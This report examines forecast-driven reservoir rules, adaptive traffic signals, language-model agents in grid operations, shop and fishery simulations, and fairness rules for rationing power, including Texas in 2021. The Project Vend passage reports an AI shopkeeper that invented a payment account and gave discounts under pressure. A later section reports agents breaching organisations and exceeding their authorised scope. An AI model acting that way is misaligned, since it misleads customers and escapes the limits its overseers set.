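The US Army Corps of Engineers, which controls flood releases at Lake Mendocino, approved trials of forecast-informed operations for the 2019 and 2020 water years and again for 2021–2026. Russian River Flood Control's *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations (FIRO)* describes a proposal to add this approach to the permanent rules. Operators could use five-day streamflow forecasts from the National Weather Service to decide when to store up to 11,650 acre-feet of water in reservoir space reserved for floodwater.

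That would raise the amount they can keep in midwinter by 17%, from 68,400 to 80,050 acre-feet, and leave at least 42,350 acre-feet of the winter flood space empty. To clear the extra water within the five-day forecast, they would need to release an average of 2,330 acre-feet a day. The Corps' operators keep full authority over releases, so a forecast cannot trigger or stop one automatically.

The project's planners tested the alternatives before proposing the change. *Lake Mendocino Forecast-Informed Reservoir Operations (FIRO) Full Viability Assessment (FVA)* (2020), by the engineering consultancy HDR, compared five operating plans on 16 measures, including how often flows of different sizes would reach four communities downstream.

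The trials increased the lake's dry-season stores of drinking water, according to Water News Network's *New Report Confirms Benefits of Forecast-Informed Reservoir Operations at Lake Mendocino* (2021). The 11,650 acre-feet is the most operators may add, not the average gain. In a year with a wet spring, the reservoir might have filled even under the old rules. But the gain in any one year is easier to isolate than South Bend's, because engineers can use the guide curve as a baseline to calculate how much water the old rules would have released and compare it with what the operators kept.

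Flood safety is harder to establish from trials, because eight winters would probably not include a once-in-a-century storm. The unused flood space and the simulations are therefore more important evidence than the lack of a disaster so far.

Forecasts can also help operators make more room for floods than the old rules require. The California Department of Water Resources' *New report shows implementation of Forecast-Informed Reservoir Operations at Lake Oroville* (2025) finds that this could reduce flood risk below Lake Oroville and New Bullards Bar. Ralph, James and colleagues (2025), who assessed the plan, caution that operators need confidence in the forecast to release water early. A false alarm could waste stored water, but if the forecast missed a storm, the reservoirs would still have the flood space that the old rules require. A missed storm is more dangerous at Lake Mendocino,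 where the extra stored water would take up flood space.

### How adaptive traffic signals work

Most traffic signals follow preset timing plans or respond to vehicles at a single junction. Adaptive signals use cameras or other sensors to track traffic across several junctions and continually adjust their timing. Aleksandar Stevanovic, an engineer at the University of Pittsburgh, estimates in Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?* that only 4–5% of US signals are adaptive. One reason is that the most common adaptive systems cost tens of thousands of dollars per junction upfront.

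A simple way to allocate green time is to compare each road's traffic with the rate at which its queue can clear. If y(i) is the first number divided by the second and G is the total green time in a cycle, road i receives

g(i) = G · y(i) / Σ y(j).

Suppose 900 vehicles an hour arrive on a main road and 450 on a side road, and either queue can clear at 1,800 an hour. The ratio of arrivals to clearing rate, y, is 0.5 for the main road and 0.25 for the side road. If an 80-second cycle loses 8 seconds to changes between signals, the main road gets 48 seconds of green and the side road 24. The side road can then handle 540 vehicles an hour. If a football match raises its traffic to 600 an hour, its queue grows by 60 vehicles an hour under a fixed plan. An adaptive signal can change the split to about 43 and 29 seconds, which is enough for both roads.

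Neighbouring signals also need coordinated timing. If two junctions are 400 metres apart and traffic moves at 50 km/h, the second signal should turn green about 29 seconds after the first, so that a group of cars reaches each junction on green. This is called a "green wave". The same timing can delay traffic in the other direction. With an 80-second cycle and 48 seconds of green, cars that leave the second junction at the start of its green would reach the first after its signal had turned red and wait 22 seconds. The controller has to balance the two directions or favour the busier one.

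Surtrac, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, plans signal timing separately at each junction. Every few seconds, it groups approaching vehicles, searches for the order of green signals that would clear them with the least delay, and sends neighbouring junctions a forecast of the traffic heading their way. In a 2012 pilot at nine junctions in Pittsburgh, its developers used timed test drives to compare it with the previous timing plans. They reported that travel times fell by about 25% and waiting times by about 40%. The results are promising, but the developers were testing their own system on a small network.

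### Google's Green Light

Google's Green Light uses driving patterns from Google Maps to find traffic signals that may be causing unnecessary stops, and recommends changes to their existing timing plans. It needs no new roadside equipment. The Seattle Department of Transportation, the first North American partner, describes it as a new source of data for adjusting signal timing. City engineers keep direct control of the lights and decide whether to make the recommended changes, which can take as little as five minutes, according to Google's account on a City of Boston page.

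Google Research's *Green Light* reports a potential reduction of up to 30% in stops. Google's *Project Green Light's work to reduce urban emissions using AI* bases this figure on the company's own comparison of traffic before and after changes in 2022 and 2023. The figure of up to 10% for emissions comes from a model, not from measurements of exhaust. Popular Science noted that Google had not published official numbers.

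An "up to" figure is the best result, not the average. Google's comparison may also overstate the effect, because engineers tend to adjust junctions that have recently performed badly, and some of those would have improved anyway as roadworks ended or traffic returned to normal. A better trial would list suitable junctions, adjust a random half and compare the two groups over the same weeks.

### Pedestrians and diverted traffic

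Signals that help drivers can make pedestrians wait longer. Each change between greens wastes a few seconds, so longer cycles can move more cars. If pedestrians arrive at random and can start crossing during w seconds of a cycle that lasts C seconds, their average wait is

(C − w)² / 2C.

With a 10-second walk signal, lengthening the cycle from 80 to 120 seconds raises pedestrians' average wait from 31 to 50 seconds. It also cuts the share of time lost to signal changes from 10% to 7%, so a trial that measured only vehicles would record an improvement. Engineers can limit the cycle length and set a minimum crossing time, but they also need to measure how long pedestrians actually wait, which they can't get from Google Maps driving data.

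Faster roads can also attract drivers from other streets. This may relieve those streets or create queues at the next junction, where the signals have not been adjusted. If a change cuts emissions per vehicle by 10% but traffic increases by 12%, emissions on that road rise by about 1%. Whether the city's total also rises depends on how many of the extra drivers came from other roads and how many would not otherwise have travelled. A trial needs traffic counts on nearby streets to distinguish between the two groups.

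### Feedback, reversal and the cost of mistakes

| System | How soon results appear | How easily operators can reverse a decision | Cost of a serious mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water pump | Minutes to hours | They can restart the pump, but refilling the tank takes hours | Too little water for a fire or after a burst main |
| Sewer gate | Minutes | They can move the gate back, but cannot recover spilled sewage | Sewage in a river or in homes |
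| Reservoir release | Hours to days | They can stop releasing water, but cannot get it back | A flood, or a shortage months later |
| Traffic signal | Seconds to minutes | They can restore the old timing within minutes | Usually delay, although unsafe signals can cause collisions |

Of these systems, traffic signals are the easiest to recover from mistakes in, as long as separate equipment prevents conflicting green lights. If one approach gets too little green time, a visible queue forms and the controller can correct the timing in the next cycle, so it is practical to experiment on ordinary days. Reservoir operators have far fewer chances to learn, and the most important storms may be decades apart.

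The clearest gains came where a fixed rule had left capacity unused. South Bend had room in some pipes while others overflowed, and Lake Mendocino kept flood space empty during dry weather. Sensors or forecasts showed when that capacity was available. The comparisons do not show that the software was better than an expert operator with the same information.

Quick feedback also affects how much authority software needs. During a storm, staff would struggle to coordinate many sewer gates every few minutes, so South Bend benefits from automatic control. But Ruggaber and colleagues report that the city tested the valves manually during a real storm before fully automating them. At Lake Mendocino, operators usually have days to consider a release. Removing their approval would save little time and would remove a check on decisions that could flood communities downstream.

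## Language models as operators and managers

The optimisers and learned controllers described so far take and return numbers, and an engineer has to set up each problem for them. A language-model agent can start from a question such as "What happens if we take this line out for maintenance on Tuesday?" and work out which data and programs it needs. Grid operators and laboratories are trying such agents in planning offices and control rooms, while other researchers have had them manage shops and simulated fisheries.

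### How an agent uses grid software

A language model by itself only produces text. To let it do more, developers give it tools, which are small programs with a name, a description and a fixed input format. When the model writes a request in that format, ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next.

Jin, Kim and Kwon (2025), in *GridMind*, describe a prototype from Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois that works this way. Suppose an engineer asks it to raise the demand at one bus to 50 MW:

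1. The model identifies the grid, the bus and the new value.
2. It looks up the last solved plan and any changes the engineer has already made.
3. It calls a tool that changes the demand in the grid model and solves AC optimal power flow again.
4. Software checks that the solver finished and that the plan respects the operating limits.
5. The model explains the result in words, and the software stores the numbers with a record of how it got them.

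If a check fails, the system can change the solver's settings, try another method or ask the engineer to clarify the request.

An agent's tools determine what it can do. GridMind's tools work entirely inside a computer model, so a mistaken call cannot switch off a real power line. The same language model would have supervisory control if someone gave it a tool that sent setpoints to equipment.

Slides from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2026) describe two other prototypes. Raphson, an assistant for grid studies, drafts a scope of work for an engineer to approve, then runs batches of simulations and writes a report. aLLarMa answers operators' questions about alarms. A 2026 update added basic suggested actions, so it now recommends what to do as well as supplying information.

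### Why a solver's answer deserves more confidence

A power-flow solver can check its own answer against the equations. Suppose a wire with a resistance of 0.1 connects a source at voltage 1 to a device that uses 0.5 units of power. The voltage V at the device depends on the current, which itself depends on V:

V = 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 / V.

The solver starts with a guess of 1 and puts it into the right-hand side, which gives 0.95. Putting in 0.95 gives 0.9474, the next round gives 0.9472, and after that the value barely changes. At 0.9472 the current is (1 − 0.9472) / 0.1 = 0.528, so the device receives 0.528 × 0.9472 = 0.5 units of power, as required. An answer of 0.93 might look just as plausible, but the device would then receive 0.65 units, so that answer would fail the check.

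A language model that writes the answer as text predicts likely words, with no guarantee that they satisfy the equations. *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (Chen, Huang and Sun, 2026) tested three models on this kind of repeated calculation for a grid with only three buses. The best combination of model and prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro with a plain description of the problem, came within 5% of the right answer in 54% of 50 cases and within 1% in 10%.

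Gemini's accuracy fell from 54% to 16% when the prompt numbered its instructions and asked the model to show each round of the calculation. When the researchers repeated the test on 100 new cases, however, the best result was still only 53%, and it came from a prompt that asked for the working. The tests are therefore stronger evidence that accuracy is low than that any particular wording helps or hurts.

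Access to a solver makes a much larger difference. *VeraGrid-Agent* (Tripathi, Mohsenian-Rad and Raissi, 2026) tested seven models on 150 multiple-choice questions about an eight-bus local network with rooftop solar panels and a battery. Each question had four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The models scored 41–49% without a solver and 97–100% with one, and newer models had no clear advantage without one.

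The models gave eight wrong answers out of 1,050 when they had the solver. In seven of these, the solver ran properly but the model drew the wrong conclusion. Typical mistakes were calculating a line's losses from the power at only one end and confusing the power a solar panel supplied with the power it had to hold back. In the other case, the model answered without using the solver.

The same solver also produced the answer key, so the test could not detect errors in the network data, such as a line limit recorded as higher than it really is. The network was tiny, and its balanced model left out complications that real local networks have.

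### Where GridMind still relies on the language model

Jin and colleagues tested GridMind with six language models on a standard 118-bus grid and report that every model solved the dispatch problem every time. But a sample session shows why people still need to check the results. Its summary listed total demand of 4,242 MW and total generation of 3,868 MW, a shortfall of 374 MW, or about 9%. The software rated the solution's convergence as good, even though GridMind's design calls for generation and demand to balance almost exactly.

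The agent did notice the gap, suggested that the totals might come from inconsistent data, and recommended several checks. This was useful, but an engineer who stopped reading at "Converged: Yes" near the top of the summary would have missed the problem.

The models also differed on which line failures would be most dangerous. Five chose the same five lines and reported a worst overload of 137%, but GPT-5 Mini chose a slightly different set and reported 165%. Jin and colleagues had no reference answer for this task. GridMind leaves the ranking to the language model, which weighs overloads, low voltages and lost supply against each other.

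In Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind*, Kibaek Kim, one of the developers, says that all numerical results and recommendations come from tested tools. His claim is more convincing for the numbers than for the recommendations. The grid has fewer than 200 lines and transformers, so a conventional program could test every outage and rank the results by a fixed rule. Engineers might disagree with the rule, but they would get the same ranking every time.

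Longer tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong after a correct calculation. *PowerBench* (2026) found that leading models did reasonably well on questions about a single device but struggled to analyse several together. Many failures came after the agent had retrieved the evidence it needed.

*RestoreBench* (2026) tested AI systems on repairing 46 grid models whose power-flow calculations could not reach a solution. Agents that could use a simulator generally repaired more of them than a plain chatbot did, but some failed because they proposed invalid actions or ran out of time.

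Repeating a task can also give different results. *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (2026) ran six models ten times each on studies of how a grid behaves just after a fault. Two models completed the work every time, two succeeded nine times, one seven times and one never. At a 90% success rate, an engineer who used an agent for 20 independent studies would have an 88% chance of at least one failure. Obvious failures are manageable, but a wrong answer that looks complete is more dangerous. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a separate program to check, by recalculation, whether the agent's proposed solution is physically valid.

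### EPRI's test of power-system knowledge

An agent also needs enough engineering knowledge to choose the right calculation and interpret the result. In December 2025, EPRI published a test of that knowledge, with more than 2,100 questions that 94 specialists wrote on 35 topics. Each model took each of the test's three phases three times: multiple-choice questions, the same questions with web search, and open-ended questions with web search (EPRI, 2025).

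The leading models scored 83–86% on the multiple-choice questions. Web search added only 2–4 points and sometimes brought in irrelevant or misleading material. When EPRI removed the answer options, accuracy fell by an average of 27 points.

EPRI's *Open Power AI Consortium Member Representative Committee Meeting* (2025) gives these scores for four models, with harder questions counting for more:

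| Model | Multiple choice with web search | Open-ended with web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88% | 63% |
| Grok 4 | 88% | 52% |

Lucky guesses probably explain only a small part of the fall. If each question had four options, a model that could answer 80% of them correctly and picked at random on the rest would score about 85%. The options probably also helped the models pick correct answers that they could not produce on their own. A control-room engineer rarely gets a list of four possible explanations that includes the right one, so the open-ended scores are more relevant to the job.

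EPRI reports that the top models scored only 46–71% on expert-level questions. Behr (2025), in *Advanced AI fails test on grid knowledge*, reports that GPT-5 scored 63% on the hardest open-ended questions and the other models scored 46–59%. These figures don't show how models compare with people, because EPRI's announcement includes no scores for engineers on the same test.

All these models date from 2025, and developers have since released stronger ones. According to EPRI's *The Power Sector's AI Benchmarking Hub*, the institute adds new models to its live benchmark and plans pilots in which utilities measure accuracy, trust and operational effects. Those pilots should provide better evidence about agents than the original test, which measured knowledge and did not give the models grid solvers. For now, EPRI Journal advises utilities to begin with work such as summarising and drafting,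 where mistakes are easy to spot and do little harm.

### California's outage-review system

The most substantial control-room example comes from California. Owners of power stations and lines must ask the grid operator, CAISO, for permission to take equipment out of service for maintenance, and CAISO has to check each request. A wrong date or missing detail can affect market calculations and reliability studies. In *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* (Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan), two CAISO staff compare the work to airport security, because every item needs checking and one error can have serious consequences.

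CAISO began with a pilot of Genie, a system from the software company OATI. Genie looks for anomalies in new requests, retrieves similar past cases and operating procedures, and suggests next steps. It was in daily use by July 2026, according to Khuhro in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, a report on a panel at an engineering conference in Montreal.

CAISO also oversees reliability for much of the western United States, a role in which it receives more than 500 new requests for power stations and 200 for transmission equipment each day. Khuhro estimates that reviewing them takes about 40 analyst-hours a day. Genie analyses more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night, before the reviewers start work. One agent writes the nightly report, another answers questions with citations to procedures and past data, and a third monitors critical outages and sends alerts.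 Human reviewers see the evidence and keep final authority.

Eight minutes for 500 requests is about one second each, and 40 hours for 700 requests is about three and a half minutes each. Reviewers still have to read the report and make the decisions, so the difference does not measure the labour saved. It would be useful to know how many hours reviewers spend now and how many errors reach the market or the control room.

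This is the vendor's account, since Khuhro is a senior vice-president at OATI, but he attributes the results to a presentation by CAISO's Gopakumar Gopinathan. CAISO's own article describes the earlier pilot and confirms that the system's suggestions are advisory. The article says the prototype should speed up checks if it meets its performance targets, but gives no measured speed or error rate.

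Neither account gives the share of problems that the system misses. When an audience member asked the Montreal panel how to test for such misses, the panel recommended comparing AI results with established methods, testing each use separately and keeping people involved as a second check. This advice is sensible, but human reviewers can catch what the software misses only if they still examine requests that it has passed as normal.

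Suppose 10 of each night's 500 requests contain a serious error. If the system catches nine of them and also flags 5% of the sound requests, reviewers receive about 34 flagged requests. If they check only those, they will miss the one serious error among the other 466. To estimate the miss rate, CAISO could have staff fully review a random 50 of the unflagged requests each night without seeing the software's report. They would find a missed error about once every nine nights, so CAISO would have a reasonable estimate after several months.

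Testers can also measure misses in simulated emergencies, because they know which problems they inserted. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon's cloud business plan to test AI tools for grid operators in various scenarios at the laboratory's operations centre, according to a release that AZoM published. Such tests could include rare events that would not appear in a few months of ordinary maintenance requests.

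### Running a shop for months

Grid studies usually test a single answer, but a manager also has to deal with the consequences of earlier decisions. *Vending-Bench* (2025) tests this with a simulated vending machine. The agent orders stock, sets prices and pays daily fees, and its score is based on the money and stock it has at the end. Each task is simple, but performance often gets worse over a long run.

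The best model in the original experiments ended with more on average than the one person who tried the task, a very small human baseline. Every model also had runs that went badly wrong. Some agents misread delivery dates or forgot orders, then based later decisions on those mistakes. These failures did not clearly coincide with the model's working memory filling up, so more memory alone might not prevent them.

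Small error rates matter more over long runs. An agent that makes an uncorrected error in one step out of 1,000 has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error. A controller that acts every five minutes takes 1,000 steps in three and a half days. Regular checks against the real stock or sensor readings help by stopping one error from affecting everything that follows.

According to *AutoVend* (2026), Vending-Bench 2 extends the task to a simulated year, and its Arena version makes several agents compete. Other recent tests cover a supermarket and groups of online stores. *AutoVend* also points out that an agent's final balance reveals little about why it succeeded. The agent might have made money through good purchasing, or through a lucky price that hid poor stock control.

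In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, in an experiment called Project Vend. The model found suppliers and responded to customers' requests, but lost money, partly because it sold some items below cost and let staff talk it into discounts. It also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. In a second phase, with newer models and better business software, the shop mostly stopped losing money, although staff could still persuade the agent to consider bad deals.

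Such mistakes are easy to recover from in a friendly office. The losses in Project Vend show that the agent was a poor manager, but no human shopkeeper worked under the same conditions, so we can't tell how much better a person would have done. For infrastructure, the discounts are a more relevant warning than the losses, because someone who wants priority for a repair or a larger water allocation also has a reason to argue with whoever is in charge.

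### Sharing a fishery

GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests whether several agents can share a resource without exhausting it. The resource is a lake of fish, a pasture or a river that factories pollute. *Theory of Scene* (2026) gives the numerical rules. The lake holds up to 100 units of fish, and each agent privately chooses how much to catch. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 units, and the fishery collapses if the stock falls below 5. A run lasts at most 12 rounds, each representing a month. In the standard version, agents can talk between catches.

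With five agents, each can safely catch 10 units a month. The catch of 50 leaves 50, which doubles back to 100. If each takes 12 instead, only 40 remain and the lake recovers to 80. Another catch of 60 leaves 20, which grows to 40. In the third month the agents try to catch 60 again and empty the lake. Their total catch is 160 units, compared with 600 over the year at 10 units each a month.

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) recounts that only a small fraction of the models in the original study sustained the resource, and that most failures came from poor reasoning about long-term effects. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) reports that larger commercial models survived more often.

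*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) repeated the experiments, including a version that tells each agent the largest catch that would be sustainable if everyone took the same amount. Large models could sustain the resource with or without this hint, but smaller ones failed without it. The hint's effect suggests that the smaller models failed partly because they got the arithmetic wrong, not just because they did not cooperate.

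A simple rule would do better than many of these agents. If each of the five agents always takes a tenth of the fish in the lake, the remaining half doubles and the stock never falls. A water company could write a similar limit into its pumping software without asking agents to negotiate. Negotiation might be more useful when needs differ or the resource recovers unpredictably, but neither is true in the basic game.

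The results may not apply to the strongest models of 2026. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (August 2026) still used older models such as GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 in its GovSim experiments. It also gave every agent in a group the same model, whereas agents run by different companies may use different models and have conflicting instructions.

### Agents that exceed their authority

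In 2026 developers also reported that agents had taken unauthorised actions. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, according to Anadolu Agency. In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

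These cases show that a capable agent may act outside its instructions, but they did not involve agents running power or water systems and give no failure rate for such work. A human operator can also exceed their authority, but an agent can act much faster, and many copies of it may share the same fault.

The consequences of an agent going beyond its task depend on its permissions. If an outage-review agent can only read requests and write reports, it might produce a misleading report. If it can also approve requests, it might allow two lines to go out of service at once when the grid needs at least one of them. A control room that lets an agent operate equipment therefore needs evidence that the agent can do its task and will stay within it.

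## Choosing what to optimise when supply is short

Every agent in the simulated fishery has the same needs, so equal catches are an obvious way to share the fish. Real users of water or power differ in how much they need and in what they lose without it. When there isn't enough for everyone, someone has to decide how to weigh those losses before software can calculate a plan.

Suppose a drought leaves a water company with 100 units of water for two districts that each need 80. A unit is worth 3 in district A and 2 in district B. The simplest rule is to maximise total value. A gets its full 80 and B gets the other 20, for a total value of 80 × 3 + 20 × 2 = 280.

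Max-min fairness makes the smallest share as large as possible. If the company measures shares by water, each district gets 50 units, worth 250 in total. If it measures them by value, A gets 40 units and B gets 60, so each district's share is worth 120.

Proportional fairness maximises the sum of the logarithms of the districts' benefits. Under this rule, a small transfer is worthwhile if the recipient's percentage gain exceeds the other district's percentage loss. From a split of 80 and 20, moving one unit from A to B reduces A's benefit by 1.25% and increases B's by 5%. Transfers to B remain worthwhile until the split is 50 and 50. The values of 3 and 2 don't affect this split, because multiplying a district's benefit by a constant doesn't change its percentage gains.

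| Rule | A | B | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total value | 80 | 20 | 280 |
| Proportional fairness | 50 | 50 | 250 |
| Max-min, counting water | 50 | 50 | 250 |
| Max-min, counting value | 40 | 60 | 240 |

A solver can find any of these plans and prove it is the best under its rule, but the proof gives no reason to prefer that rule.

Some of the conflict between total value and fairness comes from describing needs too crudely. If the first 30 units of water in each district are for drinking and washing and are worth 10 each, maximising total value gives A 70 units and B 30. Both districts then have enough for drinking and washing, but someone still has to decide that those units are worth 10.

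### Using willingness to pay to measure need

Planners often estimate value by what people would pay, which depends on their wealth as well as their need. A rich household might pay $50 to keep a pool heated through a power cut, while a poor one could offer only $10 to keep an oxygen machine on. An optimiser using those figures would heat the pool. This method disadvantages poor people most, especially those who are ill or caring for someone who is.

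The electricity industry's standard measure is the value of lost load, the cost to customers of each megawatt-hour they need but don't receive. Brattle's *Value of Lost Load Study for the ERCOT Region* (2024) estimates it at $35,685 for a one-hour cut across the area served by ERCOT, the main Texas grid operator. The consultancy surveyed customers about both the costs of power cuts and their willingness to pay to avoid them, according to Brattle's *Estimating the Value of Electricity Reliability*. Sergici, in *Value of Lost Load (VOLL) Study for the ERCOT Region*, gives these figures per megawatt-hour:

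| Customers | One-hour cut | 16-hour cut |
|---|---|---|
| Homes | $3,964 | $1,091 |
| Small businesses | $666,907 | $239,280 |
| Medium and large businesses | $22,721 | $9,463 |
| All customers | $35,685 | $13,581 |

The one-hour figure for small businesses is 168 times the figure for homes, probably in part because a shop can lose a lot of trade while using little electricity. An optimiser that used these figures to minimise the total cost of cuts would black out every home before any small business.

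It would also concentrate the cuts on the same homes. Disconnecting 1 MW of homes for 16 hours would cost 16 × $1,091 = $17,456, while sharing the cut among 16 neighbourhoods, for one hour each, would cost 16 × $3,964 = $63,424. Yet most people would think the shared cut is fairer, and it would be much safer in freezing weather.

Texas regulators adopted the $35,685 figure in August 2024. According to Utility Dive, ERCOT describes it as a way to weigh the benefits of future investment in reliability. Using an average is easier to defend for that purpose than for deciding who loses power.

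### How Texas rationed power in 2021

In February 2021 a winter storm froze power stations across Texas and disrupted their gas supply. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) reports that ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, ordered utilities to disconnect up to 20,000 MW of demand, and that the cuts lasted nearly three days. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died, mostly from causes connected with the outages, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning.

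ERCOT set how much power to cut, and local utilities chose which circuits to disconnect. A circuit is a line that typically supplies hundreds of customers or more. San Antonio's utility divided about 600 circuits into three groups, according to Texas Public Radio (2021). One group helped keep the grid stable, and another supplied critical customers such as hospitals, police stations and military bases. Most of the cuts fell on the third group.

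Utilities normally rotate cuts so that each neighbourhood loses power only briefly. This works only if there are enough circuits to rotate among. Utilities in ERCOT's area must reserve circuits carrying at least 25% of demand for automatic disconnection, which protects the grid from collapse if generation suddenly falls. FERC and NERC put the cuts ordered on 15 and 16 February at 14–28% of demand.

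Suppose a city has 100 equal circuits, of which 25 are in the automatic reserve and 40 serve critical customers. That leaves 35 to share the cuts. If 14 must be off at any time, a perfectly even rota cuts power to each of the 35 for just under 10 hours a day. If 28 must be off, each loses power for about 19 hours a day, while the critical circuits lose none.

During the 2021 power cuts, Austin's utility told customers that it had no other non-critical circuits to rotate, the Austin Monitor reported. Many residents lost power for days, while neighbourhoods on critical circuits never did, according to KUT (2021), the city's public radio station. Texas had rotated cuts in 2011, but those lasted 7.5 hours, compared with 70.5 hours in 2021 (S&P Global, 2021).

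Most of the gas production and processing sites that FERC and NERC surveyed were not on the protected list, so some of the power cuts reduced the fuel supply to gas-fired power stations. FERC and NERC could not establish how much this worsened the shortage, because the storm also knocked out power to gas sites. An optimiser with the same list could have made the same mistake.

### Who lost power and for how long

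Keeping a hospital's power on during a blackout usually means keeping it on for everyone else on its circuit. Alison Silverstein, an energy consultant quoted in E&E News' *Utility data reveals uneven toll of Texas blackouts*, calls these neighbours "essentially freeloading" and says areas without critical customers tend to have more low-income residents.

Satellite images suggest that this explains only a small part of the disparity. Shah (2023), in *The inequitable distribution of power interruptions during the 2021 Texas winter storm*, compared night-time lights before and during the storm in small census areas. About 18–19% of people in predominantly white areas lost power, compared with 33% in areas with the largest minority populations. A critical facility in the area lowered the odds of an outage by only 16%. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of an outage rose with income,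 and wealthier areas with large minority populations fared worst.

Lee, Maron and Mostafavi (2022), in *Community-scale big data reveals disparate impacts of the Texas winter storm*, also found a racial disparity but reached the opposite conclusion about income. In Harris County, which includes Houston, low-income and minority areas had longer and more severe outages. Lee and colleagues inferred outages from falls in mobile-phone activity, which can also happen when people leave home.

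The best household evidence on the length of outages is a telephone survey of 753 households in eight Texas metropolitan areas. *Social Disparities in the Duration of Power and Piped Water Outages* (Grineski, Collins and colleagues, 2023) reports an average of 42 hours without power. After adjustment for income, housing and other factors, the estimate was 58.6 hours for Black householders and 34.8 for white householders. Households with children went without power for 45.7 hours, compared with 34.3 for those without children. Income had no clear effect. Respondents were recalling events from five months earlier, so the exact hours are uncertain.

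The evidence is fairly consistent on race and mixed on income. But none of these methods can separate deliberate power cuts from storm damage, so they do not show that utilities' choices caused the disparity. E&E News' *Texas grid crisis exposes environmental justice rifts* reports that critics complained of a lack of oversight of those choices, while Oncor, the largest power distributor in Texas, said technical factors determined where it cut power.

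### Whether an algorithm would have helped

No algorithm could have replaced the missing power, and in the example city even a perfect rota leaves 35 circuits off for 19 hours a day each. Splitting the critical circuits would help more. If the utility could disconnect half of the demand on them without affecting the hospitals, the equivalent of 55 circuits could take turns, and each would be off for about 12 hours a day. Austin has since installed switches that can divide a circuit of 100 homes into two groups of 50, according to KUT (2021). Austin's utility could not say definitively whether its changes had better prepared the city for a similar storm.

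Software could have tracked how long each circuit had been off and used any spare circuits to relieve the worst-hit areas, but it would still have needed a rule for sharing the outages. *Optimal Rotational Load Shedding via Bilinear Integer Programming* (2018) compares a rota that gives every zone equal turns with one that minimises an estimated cost. The equal rota costs 465,640 units and the optimised one 360,210, or 23% less. Whether this is an improvement depends on the cost assigned to each zone's outages.

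Even "equal" is ambiguous, because a utility could give every zone the same hours without power or cut the same amount of energy from each. If one zone uses 20 MW and another uses 5 MW, cutting equal energy leaves the smaller zone without power for four hours for every hour in the larger one.

Technical objectives can also favour some places without anyone intending it. Long power lines lose energy, so software that minimises those losses tends to cut off remote places first, as *Equity-aware Load Shedding Optimization* (2024) points out. The paper proposes a fairness constraint based on the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. *Fairly Extreme* (2023) also uses a fairness constraint and tests how much extra demand the operator must cut as the constraint becomes stricter.

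For planned shutoffs that prevent power lines from starting wildfires, *Sharing the Load* (2022) puts the choice in a single weight, β, between 0 and 1. In simplified form, the software minimises

β × (total demand cut) + (1 − β) × (unfairness).

The unfairness score accounts for cuts on earlier days. At β = 1, only total demand counts, and at β = 0, only fairness does. The operator chooses β, so the trade-off is explicit, and a regulator could compare the results for several values before the fire season.

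An algorithm would probably have made a modest difference to who lost power in Texas, and almost none to how much power utilities had to cut. Its main advantage would have been that utilities would have had to write down their rule for deciding who lost power, so people could have challenged it before the storm.

### Central planning and dispersed knowledge

Economists have long argued over whether a central planner could allocate resources well even with an agreed objective. Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) argues that the facts a planner would need are scattered among millions of people. A factory manager knows which machine is about to fail, and a shopkeeper knows what customers will accept instead of their usual brand. This knowledge changes constantly, and much of it is hard to put into words. Prices let people act on it without reporting it to anyone. If tin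 becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it, even if they never learn why it is scarce.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange had answered earlier versions of this argument in the 1930s. He proposed that a planning board could set prices by trial and error, raising them during shortages and lowering them during surpluses. Managers of state-owned firms would respond to those prices, so the board would not need to know everything the managers knew. In the 1960s he suggested that computers could find the right prices much faster than a market.

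The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich showed that an optimal plan produces its own prices, the shadow prices used in electricity dispatch. In the drought example, the shadow price of water under the total-value rule is 2, because one more unit would go to district B and add 2 to the total value. The planner could tell both districts to repair any leak that costs less than 2 per unit of water saved. The districts would not need to know the whole plan, and nobody would need to own the water.

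The strongest form of Hayek's objection is that Kantorovich's method needs the values of 3 and 2 as inputs, and nobody can simply collect them. Under the total-value rule, B could claim that its water was worth 4 a unit and receive 80 units instead of 20. In a market, B would have to pay for the extra water.

A market can also start from fair shares. Suppose each district receives the right to 50 units of water and may sell them. A buys 30 units from B at 2.5 each. A then has water worth 240, minus the 75 it paid, which leaves it with 165 instead of 150. B has water worth 40 and 75 in cash, a total of 115 instead of 100. Both districts gain, and the total value of the water reaches its maximum of 280. But a district's officials might sell water that its poorest residents need, and a power cut at 2 a.m. leaves little time for trade.

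Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI shifts the balance towards centralisation. In their model, AI makes local know-how usable by headquarters and lets headquarters process far more information. They predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less independence for local managers, and find early evidence largely consistent with this. Goldfarb, in a response titled *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, agrees that this is a real possibility. Machine learning could also estimate needs from people's behaviour, which is harder to exaggerate than a claim on a form.

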